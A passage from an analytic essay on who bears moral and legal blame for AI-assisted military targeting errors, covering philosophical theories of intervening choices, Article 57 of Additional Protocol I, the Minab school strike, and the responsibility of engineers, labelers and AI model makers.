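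A more basic problem with using the rule as a defense for people in a kill chain is that Hart and Honoré's wording excludes people who act in concert. The planner, the analyst, the commander and the crew act in concert as part of one operation.

Courts don't always follow the rule. When a suspect uses someone as a human shield and a police officer fires and kills that person, a court can hold the police liable for negligence and still treat the suspect as a cause of the death. Du Bois-Pedain prefers a test from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. The more we would expect the later person's act, the less it separates the earlier person from the result. In one English case, a woman threw acid over a former lover. The injuries left him in constant pain, and he eventually chose euthanasia in Belgium. Du Bois-Pedain argues that the attacker still caused his death, even though his choice was very deliberate,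 because only such terrible injuries drove him to it. The jury convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent, not of murder.

Feinberg never explained exactly what makes behavior expectable, but for target approvals, rejection rates would measure how expectable an approval is. The fewer names officers reject, the more confidently whoever compiles the list can expect each name to lead to a strike.

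### No blame, or just less of it

The strong moral version of the principle clears everyone who acted before the last free choice of blame. The philosopher Helen Frowe offers a counterexample. Attacker tells Friend that he is going to kill Victim but has lost his gun, and nags until Friend lends him one. If Victim could survive only by killing Friend, Frowe thinks Victim may do so, even though Attacker will decide freely whether to shoot.

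Her example concerns liability to defensive killing, which means having lost the right not to be killed in someone's defense. Philosophers argue about it because it affects whether an army may attack civilians, such as munitions workers, who contribute to an unjust war. Liability differs from blame, but both sides assume that it depends partly on how responsible a person is, so many of their arguments are also relevant to the kill chain.

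Adam Hosein agrees with Frowe about Friend but defends a weaker principle, on which people bear less responsibility for a harm the more choices come between them and it, and the freer those choices are. Friend is only one step away from the shooting, while politicians, generals and soldiers all make decisions between a munitions worker's contribution and the harm. Hosein thinks most such civilians are not responsible enough for it to be permissible to kill them in defense.

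Frowe replies with a pair of cases. In Fuel, ten people find a small fire in a house and decide to make it bigger, knowing the owner is trapped inside. They stand in a line and pass logs along it, and the last person throws them on the fire. The owner can survive only by killing one of the ten, no matter which. On Hosein's principle, the person throwing the logs is the most responsible, and each person further back is a little less so. Frowe sees no special reason for the owner to kill the thrower.

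In Circle, the same ten people stand around the fire and each throws logs on it. Nobody now comes between any of them and the fire, so Hosein's principle makes them all equally responsible. Frowe argues that the group's choice between a line and a ring can't affect whether the owner may kill a particular arsonist.

Hosein can fairly reply that the ten people have a common plan, which may be why their positions don't matter, and that position could still matter among people without one. The owner might also be allowed to kill any of the ten even if those at the back are slightly less responsible, as long as all of them are responsible enough. So Fuel and Circle don't refute the weak principle for a munitions worker. They count much more strongly against it in a kill chain, where the staff have a common plan and pass a target folder along much as the ten people pass a log.

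It is also unclear what being less of a cause would mean. The *Introduction* to a symposium on war and causation summarizes Carolina Sartorio's argument that nothing can be "more of a cause" than something else in a sense that affects moral responsibility. Beebee and Kaiserman, in *Causal Contribution in War*, think that causal contributions can differ in degree, but not in a way that supports neat moral distinctions between kinds of people or activities.

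Adil Haque gives another argument for protecting civilians. Morality may require you to die rather than kill an innocent person, but Haque denies that it requires you to die rather than contribute indirectly to a killing by someone else. Haque also argues that if you break a duty, others may not make you suffer more than you should have been willing to suffer to keep it. It follows that nobody may kill an indirect contributor in defense. Haque makes exceptions for people who effectively control the killer, including military commanders, and people who carry out a killing jointly, such as the van driver in an ambush.

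Frowe's Informant case tests these exceptions. Albert discovers that his neighbors are hiding Beth, a Jewish woman, in their attic, and he is about to tell the Nazi authorities. They will send her to a camp, where she will die, and she can stop Albert only by killing him. Albert doesn't control the authorities and won't join the raid. A desk officer, a superior, a raiding party and the people who put her on the train will all act after him. Frowe still thinks Beth is permitted to kill him. Frowe argues that if Haque stretches joint action to include Albert, it will also include many of the civilians Haque wants to protect.

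Haque's starting point holds up fairly well against this. A worker who makes shells because the secret police would otherwise kill her seems to have a better excuse than a soldier who shoots a child under the same threat. The weak step is inferring what others may do to people from what those people must sacrifice. Albert is under no threat and could save Beth by staying at home, so it is hard to see why having no duty to die for her should protect him.

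Frowe thinks two other facts explain why distance seems to matter. People further back are often less able to foresee the harm. A shop assistant who sells a gun knows less about how it will be used than a friend who lends it for a robbery. Killing someone at an early stage is also less likely to be necessary, because the plan may fail on its own. This holds even when no second person is involved. If a bomb-maker has to drive for several days before planting her own bombs, people should wait before killing her, as long as waiting is safe.

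More steps don't always make harm harder to foresee, either. Four relay runners may be more likely to get a baton to the finish than one runner going the whole distance. Dividing a kill chain among specialists can likewise make a strike more likely. If Frowe is right, a commander who demands 400 targets when the staff have only 300 good ones can't escape blame by pointing to the analysts who found the other 100. Blame depends on whether the commander could have foreseen that those targets would be weak cases.

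### Fully to blame for somebody else's act

*How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* (Blomberg, 2023) argues that a person can be fully to blame for what someone else freely does. It compares two ways a man called Stringer could get rid of a man called Mouzone.

In Lone Killer, Stringer shoots at Mouzone, knowing there is an 80 percent chance that Mouzone will die, and kills him. In Testimony, Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, and he tells Omar because he wants Mouzone dead. He knows Omar well enough to put the chance that Mouzone will die at 80 percent too. Omar could resist the desire for revenge, but he freely decides to shoot Mouzone and kills him.

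Blomberg starts from the idea that people directly control only their own decisions and movements. In Lone Killer, Stringer moves a finger, and the rest depends on the gun and on luck. We still blame him for the death because he caused it in roughly the way he intended and foresaw. In Testimony he moves his lips instead, but he also causes the death in roughly that way, so Blomberg concludes that he is equally to blame in both cases. Omar is fully to blame too, unlike the gun, which isn't responsible for anything.

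A free person is often a less reliable means of killing than a gun. Omar, for example, might have noticed a police car and gone home. Blomberg answers that a murderer who used an absurdly complicated machine would still be to blame if it worked as planned. Hierarchies also make people's behavior easier to predict. In another of Blomberg's cases, Stringer leads a gang and orders a subordinate to kill Mouzone.

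Anyone who thinks we are to blame only for what we directly control will reject the argument, but must then also say that Stringer, in Lone Killer, is to blame only for moving his finger or for trying to kill. Blomberg accepts that there may be legal reasons to treat the two cases differently, since a court can't easily establish what Stringer could foresee.

The argument is about intended killings. An officer who lowers a cut-off score usually doesn't want civilians to die, and Blomberg thinks that people who recklessly or carelessly lead others to commit wrongs are less than fully to blame for those wrongs. But the officer is less to blame because of their own state of mind, not because someone else made a later choice. The officer's blame would be reduced by the same amount if they had fired a missile with the same carelessness.

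### Why blame need not be divided

Blomberg rejects the "pie model" of blame, which treats blame as a fixed amount, so that any blame Omar bears reduces Stringer's. People who find Blomberg's conclusion strange may be assuming this model. If two people owe $5,000 between them, every dollar that one pays is a dollar less for the other. But if blame worked like a debt, each of the ten people in Fuel would bear a tenth of the blame for the owner's death, and a murderer could become less guilty by recruiting accomplices.

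If we reject the pie model, adding a reviewer to the kill chain doesn't by itself make anyone else less responsible. A commander who sets up a thorough review is less to blame for an error that slips through than one who doesn't, but that's because the commander took care, not because the reviewer takes over some of the blame.

Likewise, a general's reckless design of a campaign doesn't clear the officer who approved a strike without reading the file, because each person's blame depends on what that person did, knew and could have done.

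### When the later person wrongs the earlier one

Most of this debate is about whether the later choice makes the earlier person's conduct less bad. Bazargan-Forward asks whether the earlier person's involvement makes the later person's conduct worse. In one example, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer, and a vandal damages property with it. In a variation, the worker forgets to lock the parking brake, and the wind pushes the bulldozer into something. The worker is careless both times. The wind can't wrong anybody, but the vandal wrongs the worker as well as the property owners, by using the worker's mistake for a purpose the worker rejects and making the worker answerable for the damage.

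Bazargan-Forward applies this even to someone who recklessly throws guns out of a car window in a high-crime area. If a criminal picks one up and murders someone with it, the criminal also wrongs the person who threw it, although that person would be a hypocrite to complain.

An analyst might have a complaint like the construction worker's. Suppose the analyst nominates a house as a target but notes that the evidence is weak and asks for another check. If an officer approves the strike without reading the note, the officer has helped make the analyst a contributor to a wrongful death. Bazargan-Forward's principle doesn't fit this case exactly, because it concerns people who use someone's act for an end that person rejects, and the analyst and the officer usually share an end.

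Bazargan-Forward thinks the vandal has no similar complaint against the worker, who only gave her an opportunity she wanted. An officer who approves strikes can have one. If the file is wrong and a superior allows 20 seconds to read it, the officer may send a bomb to an innocent man's home without wanting to. The people who produced the file and set the pace have then wronged the officer as well as the man. Blomberg similarly suggests that in Testimony, Stringer may commit an additional wrong by making Omar guilty of a killing.

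### What an officer's approval changes

An officer who checks only that the target is male, as one source said happened with Lavender's targets, hasn't made the kind of choice that the legal rule requires. The officer can't deliberate much in 20 seconds, has hardly any information, and may be under pressure from above that makes the choice less than free. So the people who nominated the target can't use the approval to clear themselves, even if Hart and Honoré were right. Hosein's principle doesn't help them much either, because a later choice reduces earlier people's responsibility less when it isn't very free. Commanders who rush the approval therefore have a weaker claim that it reduces their own responsibility.

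None of this automatically excuses the officer. Courts can hold a doctor liable for treating a wound negligently without releasing the person who caused it. Similarly, an officer's carelessness can count against the officer without clearing anyone else. An officer who had no time and expected punishment for refusing has a good partial excuse, but one who used only 20 seconds of an available 50 minutes has almost none.

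Having more time to review a target doesn't by itself make an officer's approval informed. If the software leaves out the one report that would clear a man, an officer who approves the strike after an hour of careful reading may be blameless. Whoever was responsible for the omission still can't use that approval to escape blame, because the officer never saw the report.

The principle looks most plausible when the officer knows all the relevant facts. In another invented case, the man really is a militant, the officer knows that about 12 relatives are in the house, and the casualty allowance is 15. The officer thinks it over and approves the strike. If killing the relatives is wrong, the officer is plainly to blame. But the people who set the allowance are still responsible too, because they chose the number so that officers could approve strikes like this one, and they expected officers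 to use it.

A later choice can sometimes clear people who acted earlier of blame. Suppose an officer secretly adds the address of a man he owes money to the target list, and a crew bombs it. The planners who created the list had no reason to expect that, unless officers had done it before or the list was unusually easy to tamper with. Frowe's point about foreseeability explains why they aren't to blame. It also explains why ordinary approvals don't clear the planners, who expect them.

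### The officer as a crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and Elish worries that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame and protect the system. In two of her examples, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, much of the criticism fell on the operators and pilots.

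An officer who approves targets could easily end up in this position. The approval has a name and a time attached, while several people may have worked on the cut-off score over several months. The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues suggests that such officers may even blame themselves too readily.

If blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided, the officer's blame doesn't reduce anyone else's. But inquiries, news coverage and punishment are limited, and they can stop at the first person who seems to deserve them. A military encourages this when it answers every question about its software by saying that a human made the final decision.

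Still, the person nearest the strike hasn't consistently been made the scapegoat in the cases so far. Those punished for the attack on the Kunduz hospital ranked as high as a two-star general. After Minab, officials spread the blame so widely that nobody has been held accountable for the deaths.

The worry can also make officers seem more helpless than they are. An officer who signs hundreds of files, knowing that a 20-second check can't reveal a mistake, has at least chosen to vouch for something they can't know. Refusing may have serious consequences for the officer and may only lead to someone else taking over. But the officer can record that nobody has checked the files, which would make it harder for superiors to claim later that somebody had.

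### When the step in between is software

If a commander tells analysts to lower their standards, each analyst must still decide which weak cases to propose, and any of them can object. If the commander lowers a cut-off score instead, software adds the names and nobody makes another choice until the review. The software may be far more complicated than Stringer's gun or the wind that moves the bulldozer, but like them, it isn't a second person whose free choice could break the link between the commander and the list.

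A military that replaces analysts with software loses people who could have been responsible, but this gives the commander no excuse. The commander also doesn't take on the blame the analysts might have had, because there is no fixed amount of blame to pass on. The change can affect the risk the commander imposes, however. Bazargan-Forward calculates the risk of an earlier act by multiplying the probabilities at each later step.

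Suppose a wrong name has to get past an analyst, an officer and a crew, and each lets it through 80 percent of the time. The wrong name then leads to a strike 51 percent of the time. If software replaces the analyst and passes on every name, the figure rises to 64 percent, and a commander who knows about the increase is acting more recklessly than before. Software that caught more mistakes than the analyst would have the opposite effect.

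As with a casualty allowance, a commander can foresee how many men a classifier will confuse with fighters more easily than which men. Staff can test software on thousands of names, which they can rarely do with one analyst, and a commander who never asked for a test has little excuse for not knowing how many mistakes to expect.

A language model that reads intelligence reports, compares them and writes a reasoned recommendation seems more like a colleague than a gun. Blomberg lists several conditions that together are enough for moral responsibility, including the ability to feel and understand moral sentiments such as indignation. Nobody has shown that current models have this ability. But even if a model were responsible for its recommendations, that wouldn't clear the people who chose to use it, just as Omar's guilt doesn't clear Stringer.

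## The legal duties of those who plan or decide upon an attack

In the criminal cases about intervening choices, courts start from a death and decide who caused it. The laws of war also impose duties before anyone dies. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, places its most detailed duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The pilot's freedom to hold fire doesn't excuse a planner who neglects these duties.

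### The duties, clause by clause

Article 57 opens with a duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. Quéguiner (2006) argues in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that this clause creates duties of its own, though some lawyers read it as a preamble. The paper also points out that "military operations" includes troop movements and other activity before combat. On this reading, the duty could also cover work that staff do long before anyone plans a particular strike, such as keeping a target database up to date.

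The people who plan or decide on an attack must then do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective, but they don't have to guarantee that they are right. A state doesn't have to own the most advanced surveillance equipment, but it must use the best equipment it reasonably can and get more information if there is doubt. In Quéguiner's view, bombing on mere suspicion breaks the law, and an attack on a particular individual requires definite knowledge of that person's name and function. A list like Lavender's, with a reported error rate of one in ten, could hardly meet that standard without a serious further check. But Quéguiner's article gives no acceptable error rate, and an army could argue that no method of identification is certain.

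Those who plan or decide upon an attack must also choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimize harm to civilians. This can affect the timing and even the angle of an attack. In the Second World War, the Allies bombed some factories in occupied countries when the workers were away. In the 1991 Gulf War, commanders advised pilots to attack city bridges lengthwise, so that bombs that missed might fall into the river rather than on houses. A planner who knows there is a school beside a naval base has a similar reason to strike after classes.

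Under the rule of proportionality, planners must also refrain from an attack if they expect it to harm civilians excessively in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A casualty allowance can't replace this rule, because ten expected deaths might be acceptable for a missile battery that is about to fire on a city but clearly excessive for a lookout. According to the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, quoted in Richard's *Unofficial United States Guide to the First Additional Protocol* (2019), the comparison between civilian harm and military advantage doesn't necessarily lend itself to numbers, because it is often between unlike things and involves moral as well as military judgment.

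Lawyers measure the military advantage of an attack as a whole. Destroying one of six bridges gains little if the enemy can use the other five, so a pilot who sees only one bridge might think the strike disproportionate even when the whole operation is not. The staff who know the whole plan therefore do most of the weighing of military advantage against expected civilian harm. They must also warn civilians where circumstances permit and, when several targets offer a similar advantage, choose the one least dangerous to civilians.

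An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. The clause doesn't specify who must do this, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commentary on the protocol explains that the duty applies to planners and primarily to the people carrying out the attack. In April 1999 a NATO pilot who noticed a church near a radar site steered a weapon away after releasing it, and it exploded in the woods. The same month, NATO planners began to doubt that a convoy they had already attacked several times was military. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, and called off the attacks after receiving a report of civilian vehicles among the military ones.

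Crews rarely know enough to judge proportionality, and some scholars have argued that in a coordinated operation only the people who give the orders can be criminally responsible for misjudging it. Quéguiner thinks this goes too far, because a tank driver who sees a crowd sheltering under the target bridge can't assume that the planners took them into account, and must at least pause to let them leave or ask for confirmation.

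### Which countries the rules bind

By 2017, 174 states had joined the protocol, according to *40th Anniversary of the Additional Protocols of 1977*. The United States and Israel had not, so the treaty doesn't bind the two militaries whose AI targeting is best documented. They are still bound to most of the same duties by customary law, which comes from what states do and accept as binding. *Precautions in Attack* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) lists the duty to take constant care and all feasible precautions as a customary rule. *Principle of precautions*, a guide from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defense center, adds that this duty also binds the parties to conflicts that are not between states.

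The United States signed the protocol, but in 1987 President Reagan called it "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed" and declined to seek ratification. A State Department legal adviser nevertheless supported the principle of taking all practicable precautions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff found Article 57 militarily acceptable except for the clause on canceling attacks, which they wanted to apply only to commanders with the authority to cancel an attack.

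Richard reprints their reasons. They feared that a service member on trial for refusing to fight could use the clause as a defense. Prosecutors would then have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the expected harm wouldn't have been excessive, perhaps by revealing secrets in open court. Under the 2016 edition of the Pentagon's manual, subordinates could normally presume that an order to attack was lawful. Subordinate commanders could also cancel an attack in light of new information, unless they had orders to the contrary.

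A 2023 update moved closer to the protocol. It describes feasible precautions as "a legal requirement", according to Just Security's *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School*. It also recognizes a duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information shows otherwise, according to Kumar (2026) in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*. The earlier edition had stated that customary law contained no such presumption.

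### How junior a planner can be

When diplomats negotiated the protocol between 1974 and 1977, some delegations objected that the phrase "those who plan or decide" would burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors. The ICRC commentary concedes that the objection had some merit. But a large majority wanted one rule to cover every situation, including close combat, where a low-ranking commander may have to decide the fate of civilians on the spot. The commentary concludes that armies must train even low-ranking personnel to make such decisions properly.

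Some states limited their duties when they joined. According to the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021), Switzerland accepted the second paragraph, which contains most of the specific duties, only for officers at battalion level and above. It withdrew this reservation in 2005. Britain declared in 1998 that the duty to cancel an attack applies only to people with the authority and practical possibility to do so, which is close to what the Joint Chiefs had wanted. A pilot who can break off an attack probably still has this duty, but a sailor who has no say over the launch may not.

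This argument was about rank, but rank is a poor measure of how many attacks a person affects when a junior technician can affect many by changing a setting in targeting software.

### Cut-off scores, nominations and settings

An officer who lowers the cut-off score because the air force needs more targets for tonight seems to be planning an attack, since the officer is choosing which people the air force may attack, and that choice is a large part of planning. The protocol defines an attack as an act of violence against the enemy, so an officer who set a default score during a peacetime test, before any list existed, has a better argument that they planned no particular act of violence. That officer's carelessness might still breach the duty of constant care.

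An analyst who accepts a nomination is easier to classify as someone who plans or decides upon an attack. Quéguiner writes that the process involves "as many levels of liability as there are links in the chain", and that intelligence services are responsible for unreliable information. Voss, in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, identifies three legal decisions that depend on analysts' work: whether the target is military, whether the harm would be proportionate, and which precautions to take. If an analyst's approval turns a name into a target, it would be odd to exempt the analyst from these duties because they work in intelligence. By contrast, the analyst who noticed the school at Minab in 2019 apparently did not plan any attack.

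Contractors are the hardest case. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that failing to configure a targeting system to catch old data would itself breach the duty to take feasible precautions. That is plausible for the state, which can't shed its duties by hiring a company, but it is less clear that the contractor has personally breached Article 57. A contractor who sets the maximum age for satellite pictures on an officer's instructions is carrying out that officer's decision, while one who sits with the targeting staff and assembles the target list is much closer to planning an attack.

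### What is feasible when there is no time

States mostly define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. When Britain signed the protocol, the British definition mentioned only considerations relevant to military success. Quéguiner notes that this seemed to let armies put their own interests first, and that Britain added humanitarian considerations when it ratified the protocol.

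Lawyers then ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the same information. This test protects commanders from being judged in hindsight, but it requires their judgment to be reasonable as well as sincere. Commanders also can't avoid responsibility by deliberately staying uninformed. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence, and make sure their forces use the available technical means.

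The committee also advised against judging precautions by one incident if they had worked in a very high percentage of cases. After Minab, an American official could point to all the targets on the first day's list that were military. Quéguiner answers that lawyers must also examine the individual incident. Besides, a targeting staff that doesn't check old entries may still hit the right building many times because most of the entries are correct.

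The time available affects what is feasible, so a state that orders 1,000 strikes in a day and assigns too few people to check them might argue that nobody had time. Article 57 doesn't specify whether that would be a valid defence. The most sensible approach is to assess what was feasible for each person separately. An officer with 20 seconds may be unable to find a recent picture, but the general who set the pace could have added reviewers, shortened the list or started the checks a month earlier. Commentators quoted by Kumar argue similarly that a measure beyond a junior commander's authority may be feasible for a senior one, so the duty to get information can extend up the chain of command "to potentially the highest levels".

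A state could reply that its definition of "feasible" includes military considerations, such as the need for a fast opening attack. Quéguiner accepts quicker procedures when a target suddenly appears, as long as they leave room for precautions. The enemy has imposed the time limit in that case, and the law should take full account of it. A limit set by the attacker's own schedule deserves less weight, and the attacker should have to explain why this particular target couldn't wait.

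### What lawyers have written about Minab

The most detailed legal analysis, by the retired US Army lawyer Joseph Orenstein in Just Security, finds two separate violations. The first is of distinction, the rule that forces may attack only military targets. In Orenstein's view, an honest but negligent belief that a school is a base may reduce a person's guilt but doesn't make the strike lawful. The United States disagrees in part, since it treats a reasonable belief held in good faith as sufficient.

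The second is the failure to verify. The site was fixed, American staff could get pictures of it, and the label was years out of date. Orenstein thinks this is hard to reconcile with doing everything feasible, and the American view of good faith doesn't help much, because a belief based on a decade-old label is hardly reasonable when newer pictures are available. The attack might still have seemed proportionate, because anyone who thought the building was an empty military facility would have expected few civilian deaths. A military lawyer who relied on the same label wouldn't have found the mistake either.

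Orenstein also asks whether anyone reassessed the target between the first missile and the next. If less than a minute passed, as one teacher recalled, no one had much time to reassess it, and the duty of care fell mainly on whoever had decided in advance to fire several missiles at the building.

Other scholars concentrate on the software. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats Minab as an example of a structural problem, in which militaries feed outdated intelligence into systems designed to turn intelligence into decisions faster. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), by Natali Gbele of LMU Munich, argues that the duty to verify extends to the reliability of the AI system itself. On this view, a commander can't satisfy the duty just by having a person approve the target if opaque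 or poorly tested software has shaped what that person knows.

Gbele's demand is reasonable for an armed force as a whole, but one commander can't test a classifier between strikes. In practice, the office that approves the software has to test it and tell commanders how often and in what circumstances it is wrong. Article 57 doesn't mention such an office. Until commanders have those results, they should treat the software's suggestions as unconfirmed.

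The Asser Institute says that these systems already include functions that flag old data and prompt further checks. CNN reported in July that commanders bypassed such warnings. If the report is true, the settings worked, and the breach was that commanders ignored the warnings.

Quéguiner argues that the law doesn't require a state to buy precision weapons, but a state that owns them must use them wherever practicable to spare civilians. The same reasoning should apply to software that compares a target with recent pictures. Maven has reportedly been able to do this since the changes that followed Minab, so American commanders will have less excuse for failing to check.

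### A breach without a criminal

A state can breach Article 57 without anyone having committed a crime. Several kinds of responsibility could apply, each with its own standard of proof:

| Kind of responsibility | Who answers | Proof required |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of precautions | The state | Somebody omitted a feasible precaution |
| War crime under the Rome Statute | An individual | Intent to attack civilians or a civilian object |
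| War crime in the Yugoslavia tribunal's case law | An individual | Intent or recklessness |
| Command responsibility | A superior | A subordinate's crime, which the superior knew or had reason to know about and failed to prevent or punish |
| Dereliction of duty in US military law | A uniformed service member | A duty the person knew or should have known about, and a negligent or willful failure to perform it |

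The Rome Statute set up the International Criminal Court, and the United States hasn't joined it. Orenstein concludes that a targeting error based on old database entries falls well short of the statute's standard, because apparently nobody involved knew the building was a school. Command responsibility doesn't make superiors criminally liable for such an error either. ICRC's *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act* explains that people who allow a grave breach to happen can be criminally liable, but if no subordinate committed a crime, the superior had none to prevent. Grave breaches are the most serious war crimes and include willful killing and indiscriminate attacks on civilians, according to ICRC's *Command Responsibility*.

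Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, agrees that failing to take precautions isn't a grave breach and so isn't automatically a war crime, but thinks it can be a war crime if the people responsible were reckless and the consequences were serious. The Yugoslavia tribunal held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully. In April 2026, more than 100 US-based international law experts wrote that the Minab attack could be a war crime if it was reckless. American military lawyers, however, generally take "willfully" to mean deliberately.

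CNN's report, which came out after Orenstein and Kumar had both written, strengthens the case for recklessness. But a warning that an entry is old is weak evidence of intent, because it doesn't indicate that the building is a school.

Targeting at scale widens the gap. Suppose a planner approves 1,000 targets, knowing that about 2 percent are mistakes. The planner can be practically certain that some strikes will hit civilians, yet can truthfully say that any given target was 98 percent likely to be lawful. A prosecutor might argue that the planner knew civilians would die by mistake in the ordinary course of the campaign. The defense would answer that the crime is intentionally attacking civilians, and that the planner never meant to attack any. The defense probably has the better argument under the Rome Statute's wording, although the planner could predict the result better than many people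 who commit ordinary crimes of recklessness.

Orenstein considers dereliction of duty the more realistic charge, because it requires no intent to hit a school. It would fit an identifiable officer who was required to refresh the data and didn't, but would fit less well if ten people each did slightly less than they should have. He says it also covers only uniformed personnel, not civilian officials or contractors.

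The inquiry into Minab was administrative. Investigators must refer any sign of a war crime to criminal investigators, but Kumar finds that earlier American inquiries, from Belgrade in 1999 to Baghuz, Syria, in 2019, examined the rules of engagement without considering war crimes. A study of more than 200 such investigations, described in Just Security, found that they often relied on flawed or outdated military records. The Minab strike itself relied on an outdated record, so relying on such records would be a serious weakness in the inquiry.

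### Legal duties and moral blame

Article 57 is some evidence against the idea that whoever fires is mainly responsible for killing in war. States gave the most detailed duties to the people who plan and decide on attacks, after years of negotiation. But they also had practical reasons. Planners have the intelligence, choose the weapon and the hour, and can ask for another check, so a duty placed on them is likely to save more lives than the same duty placed on a sailor who has only coordinates. Giving planners these duties shows that they were well placed to prevent harm, but not that they are to blame whenever it occurs, since a planner who took every feasible precaution may still kill civilians through an honest mistake.

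A person the article does not cover can still be at fault. A contractor who quietly switched off the alerts for old data to make the software look faster might fall outside the phrase "plan or decide upon an attack" and still deserve a great deal of blame. Criminal courts have good reasons to demand proof of intent before sending someone to prison, but people can also be seriously to blame for carelessness.

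The Joint Chiefs' objection to the cancellation clause was likewise about discipline and what prosecutors could prove at a court-martial. Even if they were right, a pilot who sees children walk into the target area has a moral reason to hold fire.

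## Engineers, data labelers and model developers

Article 57 clearly covers an officer who approves a target list, but it hardly applies to most of the people who build the software that ranks the targets. They work months or years before a strike, usually for private companies, and few ever see a target.

### Four jobs

Labelers mark the objects in pictures or video frames, typically by drawing a box around each one and choosing a word such as "truck". A classifier learns from these marks. Somebody else decides, in written instructions, what labelers should call a man carrying something long and thin.

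Some labelers don't know who they are working for. Google bought labeling for Project Maven from Figure Eight, a company that hands out small tasks to workers online. The Intercept reported in 2019 that such workers could earn as little as a dollar an hour, and that those on Maven apparently didn't know what they were helping to build. Militaries and contractors publish almost nothing about what they tell labelers today. People who label classified images need a security clearance, so they at least know that the work is for the armed forces or an intelligence agency.

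One labeler also changes very little. A picture may be one of a million, and labeling firms often show each picture to several people and keep the majority's answer. If three people label each picture and each is right 90 percent of the time, one person's mistake changes the result only when exactly one of the other two is also wrong, which happens 18 percent of the time.

Engineers who build a targeting product decide how the software orders a list and whether the age of the intelligence appears next to the button that approves a target. Those at Palantir almost certainly know the product's purpose. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, spoke of "our weapons software" in February 2026, according to *Palantir Technologies Inc*, a profile by AFSC, a Quaker group that campaigns against such companies. Rozouvan's *Special Report*, an article for the defense publisher Janes, describes software that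 connects the sensor to the weapon after a person approves a target. In trials, a soldier gave that approval from a phone or tablet.

Companies also configure the product with the military. They connect it to databases, set up alerts and train users, so they learn how good the data is. Palantir now employs several former senior officers, some of them with high-level clearances at Central Command's headquarters, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's September investigation.

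Makers of general models are further from targeting decisions. According to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory, Anthropic's Claude supplied the part of Maven that lets officers ask for information and options in ordinary language. In March, a Pentagon official alleged that Anthropic had been asking whether American forces used its models in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic said it had not discussed specific operations with any industry partner outside routine technical matters, Fortune (2026) reported. That is a good reply to a charge of meddling, but it also suggests that the company knew little about how its model was being used. General models can make serious mistakes. Torpey mentions a special operations analyst whose chatbot falsely reported nuclear weapon components aboard a Chinese-flagged ship.

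| Test | Labelers | Product engineers | Companies that configure the product | Makers of general models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Almost none | Some, through ranking rules and defaults | More, through data sources, criteria and alerts | Little, unless the model itself ranks targets |
| Difference | Tiny for one worker | Small for one person, larger for a team | Potentially large | Depends on how soon another model can take over |
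| Discretion | Can follow the instructions or quit | Real, within the customer's requirements | Wide, but shared with officers | Wide, over training and contract terms |
| Knowledge | The pictures, and sometimes not the customer | The purpose, and how the software fails in tests | Also the faults in the military's data | General error rates, seldom particular uses |
| Stopping | None | None on the day | Can repair or withdraw a feature, but not recall a strike | Can stop supplying the model, but not recall a strike |

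An engineer who writes a ranking rule can do well on the selection test, as in the fuel depot case, but an officer has usually requested or approved the rule.

### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands": so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say, even in principle, who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson proposed judging each person separately, by whether they helped cause the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion, rather than simply blaming whoever is in charge or the organization as a whole. By this standard, a labeler who thinks the boxes they draw on images are for self-driving cars has a complete excuse.

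*Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (Radeljić, 2026), a fierce critique of Israel's conduct, argues that AI scatters responsibility among algorithm designers, data engineers, military controllers and political leaders, so that none of them fully "owns" the killing. Radeljić thinks governments exploit this to blame civilian deaths on computer errors. Governments are tempted to do this, but if blame isn't a fixed amount, dividing the work among more people doesn't make each of them less to blame. It does split up knowledge. An engineer may know that the software never compares an entry with a recent picture, and an analyst may know that a particular entry is ten years old, while nobody knows both.

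In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally do their part in it, even if their part makes little difference and they don't want every result. He starts from the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, which involved so many aircraft that no single crew's bombs made a noticeable difference to the firestorm. If people were accountable only for the difference they made, no crew would be accountable for destroying the city.

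An engineer who builds targeting software for a military takes part in this sense, but the labeler who doesn't know the military is involved does not. A company that sells a general-purpose model to the Pentagon probably takes part too, at least once it has agreed to terms for that use.

Kutz's account seems to make too many people accountable, such as the cook in Palantir's canteen. Kutz can answer that accountability takes different forms, and that the bereaved might fairly expect an explanation from someone who should not be punished. The engineers' accountability also depends on what the common project was. They wanted to help destroy Iranian military sites, not a school. If everyone had checked the targets properly, the engineers would have taken part in a campaign that included a terrible accident. But an engineer who knew that commanders were skipping checks to meet a quota, and kept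 helping them produce the target list faster, took part in something worse.

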